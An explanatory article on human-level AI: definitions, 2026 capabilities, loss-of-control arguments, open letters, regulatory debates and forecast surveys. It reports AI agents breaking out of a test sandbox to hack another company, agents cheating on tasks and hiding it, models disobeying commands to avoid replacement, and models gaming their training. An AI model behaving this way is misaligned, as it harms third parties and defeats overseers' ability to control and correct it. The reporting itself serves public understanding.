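# Warnings of human-level AI and how governments have responded

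## What is human-level AI, and why would it need rules?

Human-level AI is software that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers usually call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), "general" because it could do many kinds of work, not just one, such as playing chess. Several of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, say they aim to build it. Some of the people working on it think humans could lose control of it, and since 2023 governments have had to decide what, if anything, to do about that risk.

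The current candidates for human-level AI are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Each model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first adjust the numbers until the network predicts the next word well across a vast collection of text. Then they train it further by rewarding outputs that score well with human raters or automatic tests. No programmer writes the model's behaviour line by line. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which use a computer to work through long tasks with little supervision.

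### What AI can do in December 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities around Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, verified the result. Alpöge says the human contribution was an opening idea and a direction, and that Claude then pulled far ahead. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists other results from the same ten days, including a 16-year-old's solutions to combinatorial conjectures, produced with a home-made AI pipeline on a laptop. People still chose the problems and have to make sense of the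 answers.

AI's performance on office work is less spectacular but better measured. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is based on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on text-based tasks from the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Those figures are a year old and cover only tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt.

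AI lags well behind in physical work. After the Riemann proof, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, but no car can yet drive itself everywhere. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also reports the counterargument that driverless taxis already carry paying passengers.

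### What the terms mean

AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight in current use. Its own definition, which is close to the one in OpenAI's charter, is systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. It splits human cognition into ten abilities, worth ten points each, and measures them by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57 out of 100. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

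High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the term in a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts, and it sets a much higher bar. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor, from the same surveys, is the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. They sound like nearly the same event, yet researchers in the latest round put even odds on HLMI by 2042 and on full automation of labor only by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace and colleagues found a similar gap and could not explain it. (An older survey used the name HLMI for machines that do most professions as well as a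 typical person, which is a good deal easier.)

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field.

Whether OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said AGI had arrived with the model, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Neither defined the term. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares the model's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. One is ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal itself. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software kept its reasoning from one request to the next. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. If AGI means learning a new problem as efficiently as an ordinary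 person, there is a fair case that Astra qualifies, although the organisation that runs the test warns against treating a top score as proof.

Astra does not meet the standard for HLMI because it can't physically wire a new house, which is one of the tasks in the AI Impacts survey. It also falls short on computer tasks, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It does not meet the standard for full automation of labor either, because that standard covers every occupation and Astra can't do an electrician's job.

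The definition of AGI matters for law because a rule that applies "when AGI arrives" takes effect on whatever date the definition implies. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that whoever fixes the definition can trigger or defer regulation. Better definitions would not end the argument, though. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews gave 103 researchers one definition of AGI, and 22% thought it already existed while 4% thought it impossible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

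### Existing, in use, changing society

Many disagreements about AGI are between people who are predicting different things. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. The first is capability, when a system can first do something, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when that capability becomes part of widely used products or workflows. The third is societal transformation, when the effects begin to show up in productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

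No one knows how long the gaps will last. American factories took two to four decades to get broad productivity gains from electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after launch. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* uses "diffusion gap" for the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and gives even odds that it will last less than ten years. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks raw intelligence is no longer the obstacle. The remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation," according to Wang, quoted in Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'*.

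Governments need to respond to the stages at different times, because job losses come late and ministries can watch them build up, while a dangerous ability can do harm as soon as it exists. Between May and July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated computing environment found a way onto the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. No customer was involved, and OpenAI realised what had happened only afterwards.

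### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote of an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. He thought this explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations.

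*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which scholars date to 1965 or 1966, contains the best-known version of the argument. The paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, meaning one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. But the argument gives no reason to expect that it will be.

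Its other weak point is the speed of the loop. Let A stand for how good AI is at AI research, and suppose A grows at a rate proportional to A^k. If k is above 1, growth accelerates without limit in a finite time. If k equals 1, growth is exponential, and if k is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Experiments need chips and time as well as ideas, which pushes k down. Astral Codex Ten calls this one of the biggest unknowns and says that with far more research talent than computing power, progress could fizzle out or "go vertical".

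Researchers now call the loop recursive self-improvement, and most of those interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) saw it as a natural consequence of automating their own work. They expected AI to speed up coding, then do parts of a research project under human direction, and finally run whole research cycles alone. They differed widely on when and how fast this would happen. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, Wang thinks the loop is imminent because models that can prove the Riemann hypothesis are clever enough for AI research. That inference is doubtful because a computer can check a proof line by line, but nobody has an automatic test for which experiment is worth running.

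### Why some expect to lose control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

AI will not stop at the human level. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of this danger, cites AlphaGo Zero in its 2024 statement *The Problem*. In three days, the system went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to being able to beat any human. Go, with its fixed rules and unambiguous winner, is a favourable case for AI, and mathematics has since turned out to be another.

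Developers cannot write down everything they want from a system, so they reward what they can measure. The system may then learn to raise its score in ways nobody intended. In OpenAI's 2026 tests, some tasks were impossible to complete honestly, and some agents cheated and then tried to hide it.

As long as people can tell good work from bad, they can catch such behaviour and train against it. That gets harder as the work becomes too advanced for them to judge. Lean, a proof-checking program, could check the Riemann proof, but no such program can check a business strategy, a military plan or the design of the next AI system. A system that pursues almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. On this view, it would have that reason even if no one had built in a wish to survive.

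Competition makes all these problems worse. Sarma and colleagues note that four leading companies released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and that Anthropic and OpenAI released theirs within minutes of each other on February 5, 2026. A company that spends another three months on testing falls behind its rivals, and the public gains little unless they wait too.

MIRI concludes that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the chance at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He offers the number to show how many basic questions are still open, not as a precise estimate.

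Sceptics object that ability does not bring a drive to dominate, and that a very capable system could have no more desires than a calculator. LeCun argues that a superintelligent machine will have no desire to preserve itself unless someone programs it to. People seek status and fear death because evolution made them that way, but evolution did not shape software.

The objection works against the film version of the danger, in which a machine wakes up and wants power. It is weaker against the argument about shutdown, which requires only a goal and enough skill to plan. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models, in staged scenarios, disobeyed direct commands in order to avoid replacement. Nobody had programmed them to do this, but the researchers had built the scenarios to force a conflict, so the results show that the behaviour can occur but not how common it is in ordinary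 use. The two camps disagree about whether training produces systems with lasting goals of their own, which hold up outside the situations they trained on. The evidence so far counts against LeCun's "unless", but it falls well short of showing that a more capable system would try to take over.

Governments don't need to settle on a definition of AGI before making rules, because software that falls short of every definition could still help someone break into a power grid or make a pathogen.

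### Where a rule can take hold

Governments can regulate what people do, but not intelligence as such. They can set rules for training a model, releasing it, using it, selling the chips it runs on, and managing the company that makes it.

Training a leading model takes enormous data centres, which makes it a fairly visible point for governments to intervene. They can ask for notice of a large training run or require a licence, meaning official permission to train or release a model. Several laws decide which runs count by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb estimates this by multiplying the number of adjustable numbers in the model by the number of word fragments in its training text, then by six. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers trained on 10 trillion fragments would take 6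 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Capability is hard to define in law, so lawmakers often define the term by the computing power used to train a model. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that officials can observe computing power more easily than intelligence, but they call the measure crude. Models trained with the same computing power can differ in ability, developers can stop just short of a threshold, and companies often keep the true figures secret.

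At release, the main tool is pre-deployment testing, in which testers check a model for dangerous abilities before the public gets it. But testers may not find everything a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Testers who hadn't thought of that prompt would have concluded that the models were bad at addition.

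Rules on use apply to the hospital, employer or army that uses a model. They fit easily into existing law, but they take effect too late to prevent an accident inside a laboratory. Governments can count chips and stop them at the border, so export controls can restrict foreign developers who are outside the reach of domestic law, though those developers can get around the controls by renting computing power in a third country.

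Rules can also cover the company's own conduct, such as whether it publishes a safety plan, protects employees who speak up, and reports accidents. Hugging Face made the 2026 attack public in July, and OpenAI disclosed later that month that its agents were responsible. A duty to report could have shortened that delay, but only the part after OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

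## Who has warned about it, and what did they ask for?

A warning about AI can contain up to four claims: when a dangerous system will arrive, what it will be able to do, what harm it will cause, and what people should do about it. Hardly any of the well-known warnings contain all four. People who draft open letters have a reason to leave some out, because each extra claim puts off a few potential signers.

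### Research, then a pause

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, published an open letter called *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The 150 or so original signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. They were mostly hopeful, saying AI might eradicate disease and poverty, and they asked for research to make sure AI systems "do what we want them to do". Loss of control comes up in a twelve-page attachment, which ends with Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, worrying about superintelligent systems whose aims differ from ours.

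The letter was a deliberately mild request for research. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who circulated it, was looking for common ground between people who thought superintelligence could end the human race and people like the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was giving the field a bad name.

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published a second letter with a much harder request. The signatories wanted every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules while lawmakers caught up. The signatories warned of harms ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Apple co-founder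 Steve Wozniak and neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei did not sign, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express.

No leading lab paused. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act as coherent agents or do much deceiving. He compares slowing down to study them to learning human psychology from bacteria. That is a fair answer to anyone who wanted six months of safety experiments, but it doesn't address the signatories' other purpose of giving lawmakers time, which they could have used whatever the models were like.

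Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It did not ask companies to stop work. Hundreds of experts signed, including more than 100 professors of AI. So did Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to the guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Musk was the only leader of an AI company who had signed the pause letter, while the leaders of all the major ones signed the statement about extinction.

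### Prohibition or pacing

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute moved from seeking a pause of fixed length to seeking a prohibition. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories fear harms ranging from lost jobs and freedoms to extinction. More than 800 people signed at the launch, and the count later passed 100,000. Hinton and Bengio signed, but in October 2025 *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* listed no leader of an AI company among the signatories.

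In June 2026 Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The same month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he now wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models.

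On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the blogger Simon Willison later found 1,324. Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

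The letter's signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but they didn't have to agree that it was time to use it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this was the letter's great strength, since people could sign without sharing any particular view of how bad things might get. The signatories' personal comments varied widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Edward Hughes, chief scientist of the company Inherent, mainly wanted time to understand how AI changes society. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company but put the need for pacing "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

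### The autumn of 2026

A much blunter warning followed six weeks later. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and explained why in a thread on X, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He expected superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more likely, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

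According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared that it would have to cut corners as the race got tighter.

Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work (alignment means getting an AI system to want what its developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% within the next decade and said there was not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence. He thought the risk from current models was low and worried about what recursive self-improvement would produce. His reply contains no remedy. (The Indian Express gave the 10% figure to the researcher who quit. It came from the one who stayed.)

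OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said something similar the same week. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. Two things had changed his mind about slowing down. Since roughly the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective, going after targets unrelated to their task and sacrificing themselves for the group. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan had three steps:

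- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with governments helping where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it.

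Altman said OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Hassabis backed the direction, and Musk responded, "Dario is right", according to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

By November 30, Amodei wanted a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and meet set safety thresholds before going further. The government could block models it judged unsafe. This is close to licensing, except that a company could go ahead without approval until the government blocked it. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful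 AI first.

The waiting period would slow AI development less than it sounds. If a company released a model every four months and immediately used it to build the next one, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about seven months, but each model could still be a much bigger improvement than the last. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI makes roughly this objection in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, saying that nothing in the proposal would keep progress from accelerating dramatically. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is only 14 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts that the audits would be effective, because a company determined to game a risk report probably could. He adds that the labs have so far given their embedded evaluators less access than promised.

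Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Their stated position goes further than that of Amodei, who wants time to make powerful systems safe. Altman and Brockman think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were too far beyond their understanding.

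Two researchers outside the companies were gloomier. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that models are learning to game the grading in their training. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

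### Who gave a date?

| Warning | When | What ability | What harm | What remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | No date | Superintelligence, in the attachment | Loss of control | Research |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No date | AI that competes with people at general tasks | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | Six-month pause |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | No date | None named | Extinction | A "global priority" |
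| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Only the companies' own goal of the coming decade | Superintelligence | Lost jobs and freedoms, up to extinction | Prohibition with two conditions |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | "Close", no date | Automated AI research | Systems nobody understands or controls | Tools for slowing down later |
| Coxon, September 2026 | By the end of the decade | Self-improving superintelligence | Everyone dies | Coordination, perhaps a temporary ban |
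| Hubinger, September 2026 | Within ten years, above 10% | Superintelligence from self-improvement | Everyone dies | None |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | 6–12 months for the botnet | Swarms of agents, then self-improvement | Hundreds of billions of dollars, then worse | Evaluators, waiting periods, a government veto |

None of the five group texts contains a forecast of its own. People can agree that something is dangerous without agreeing on when it will arrive, and without a date, nobody can prove the signatories wrong. Individuals were more willing to give dates. If Amodei is right, the botnet he describes should be possible between March and September 2027.

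The lack of a date for the danger matters less for some remedies than others. Research and brakes are worth having early even if the danger is decades away. The drawbacks of a pause grow the longer it lasts, so anyone asking for one needs some idea of when the danger begins. The 2025 statement avoids this problem with its two conditions, which tie the end of the prohibition to evidence and consent instead of a date.

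The people issuing warnings have also come to disagree about the remedy. In 2015 Musk, Hawking, Russell and the founders of DeepMind all signed the same request. By 2026 campaigners and some academics wanted a ban, while company leaders wanted to keep building under supervision. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since proposed a ban in a bill.

### Is the alarm advertising?

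Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or making its products sound frightening so that they sound powerful. The timing of its warnings doesn't look good. Bloomberg notes that the June post about slowing down came days after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Amodei's September essay came out during preparations for the sale, and the blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one way people read it. Part 2 followed eleven days after trading began, and The Business Times reports that the shares rose more than 10% that day.

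The share price is weak evidence, because the stock was recovering from a fall the week before and one day's trading cannot isolate the effect of an essay. Part 2 also contained news that a shareholder might dislike. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Its chief executive was also asking for the government to have the power to block the company's products.

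Coxon is a harder case for the critics, because Anthropic staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told reporters (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, objects that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. Even if that is true, Coxon could want an audience without wanting a higher share price, and his message was that Anthropic was not acting responsibly. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team at about the same time, said the labs were underinvesting in safety, according to Singh.

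The warnings also didn't start with people who had shares to sell. Hawking had no AI company. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio is an academic who has signed calls for both a pause and a prohibition. Advertising is therefore a poor explanation for the warnings as a whole, though it may explain the timing of some. This doesn't show that the warnings are right, because people can give up money for a mistaken belief.

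### Do the companies want to shut out rivals?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and now co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, made the best-known version of this charge in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry gets the rules written to suit itself. In August 2026 Sacks called a plan for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences, and predicted that China would win while American models waited to be tested.

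Sacks's economic argument is about fixed costs. If audits and embedded evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would barely notice, but a start-up with $10 million would have to close. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks wrote that such costs are bearable for a big lab with a single family of models but don't work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses now build.

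Whether this would happen depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. Amodei's principles are for frontier AI, and a firm that adapts an existing model for its own customers uses a tiny fraction of the computing power that went into the original. A threshold based on training compute could therefore exempt almost all such firms. But lawmakers might not keep it there. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A law that covered small developers for this reason would have the effect Sacks describes.

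Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI thinks Amodei's essay is very good, but says Anthropic has supported only one federal AI bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws. The draft would also have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe. Bullock, quoted by Common Dreams, suspects that Anthropic wants rules too light to restrain it. Sacks suspects the company of wanting rules heavy enough to crush small rivals. Amodei now says that states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that obeying the federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Bullock proposes writing a strong bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

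Some of what Amodei asks for would clearly help his company. The three bills he endorsed in November would tighten controls on American chip technology, which would hold back Chinese competitors, though there is also a security argument for the controls. A complete prohibition would hurt Anthropic, because it would stop the company from building what it exists to build. Regulatory capture is therefore a good reason to examine the company's proposals closely, and to watch its lobbying more closely than its essays. But capture can't explain why Hinton and Bengio asked for more than any of the companies would accept.

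### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who study the ethics of AI and language technology, objected to the pause letter in 2023 because it focused on hypothetical future threats and neglected current misuse of AI. Gebru also objected to warnings about losing control of AI from people who had put billions of dollars into building it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, answered that "societies can manage multiple risks at once".

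In a 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about the harm AI does now. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophe, about its present effects on society or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about parliaments, which have limited time to divide between superintelligence and problems such as biased hiring software.

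Some groups that mainly work on present harms have joined the call for control. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The predicted harms are also less hypothetical than they were in 2023. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems, which is a present harm of exactly the type people had warned about, although it is very far from extinction.

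### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, whose argument that software will not want to dominate anyone was discussed earlier, has always dismissed these warnings bluntly. In 2024 he called the idea of AI threatening humanity "complete B.S." When OpenAI's safety leaders resigned that year, he wrote that before urgently working out how to control machines much smarter than people, researchers needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". That comparison is now out of date. Claude, which proved the Riemann hypothesis with Levent Alpöge in November 2026, is well ahead of a cat at intellectual work, though a cat is still better at getting around an unfamiliar room. Progress in mathematics doesn't affect LeCun's other argument, about whether software has drives, because it doesn't depend on how capable the software is.

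Sacks disputes the degree of danger more than its existence. In May 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face attack, he said that losing control of superintelligence and widespread job losses were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were hyping them "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". By December 2026 his biggest worry, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, was that a company would train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject instructions from humans, including its creator. "It seems like a recipe for Frankenstein to me," he said, referring to Anthropic.

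## How soon do researchers expect it?

Forecasts of human-level AI range from 2027 to the end of the century, depending on who answers and what exactly they are predicting. Most have moved much closer since 2022. A timeline is usually a set of probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045. The year people quote is normally the one where the chance reaches 50%, so someone who says 2045 thinks human-level AI is as likely as not to arrive by then.

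### Four surveys of published researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, keeping the questions nearly identical through at least the first three rounds (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). In 2016, researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) put the date at 2059. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and found even odds by 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. In December 2024, researchers put the even-odds date at 2042 (Portfolio, 2026), though AI Impacts did not publish that result until September 2026.

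The forecast for HLMI therefore fell from 45 years away to 18 in about eight years. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the passage of time, and the other 19 come from researchers changing their minds, mostly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT came out. All these forecasts are conditional on science continuing "without major negative disruption", in AI Impacts' words, so a respondent who expects a world war in the 2030s should answer as if it won't happen.

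The date for full automation of labor has moved even faster, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 a year later and 2098 in December 2024. News stories nearly always quote only the much earlier HLMI figure. Grace warned about this in 2022, describing her headline date as "biasedly not including" the answers about full automation. Anyone who saw only the full automation answers would think researchers expected human-level AI around the end of the century.

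Researchers also expected AI to take a long time to replace them. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and 10% by 2043, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Yet the combined forecast in the same survey was a 10% chance that machines could do every task, including AI research, by 2027. It is hard to believe that many respondents had both numbers in mind at once, though the two aren't strictly contradictory, because one is a median and the other comes from averaging.

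Each researcher contributes three pairs of a year and a probability to the average. AI Impacts asks some researchers for the year in which the chance will reach certain levels and others for the chance by certain years, and this choice affects the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes how analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and combine the curves into one, both of which require judgement.

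If the analysts average the curves, the headline year may not match what most of the researchers think. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so 2042 becomes the headline year, even though two of the three think HLMI will probably not have arrived by then.

For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It got 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The low response rate could skew the results if people who expect AI to change everything soon are more willing to answer surveys about it. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This offers some reassurance, but the opinions of those who did not respond are unknown.

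A bigger problem is that the answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate the Riemann proof by almost two years. The 2042 figure is therefore a poor guide to what published researchers think now, though it is the best available measurement of what they thought at the end of 2024.

In the same survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18%. Half of them therefore share at least some of the fear in the public warnings, but they disagree about the best pace of development. Asked what global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. While 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, only 46% said the same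 about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer.

### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys the same group of people. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, and superforecasters (forecasters with a record of accurate predictions about world events). The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and the results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

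LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

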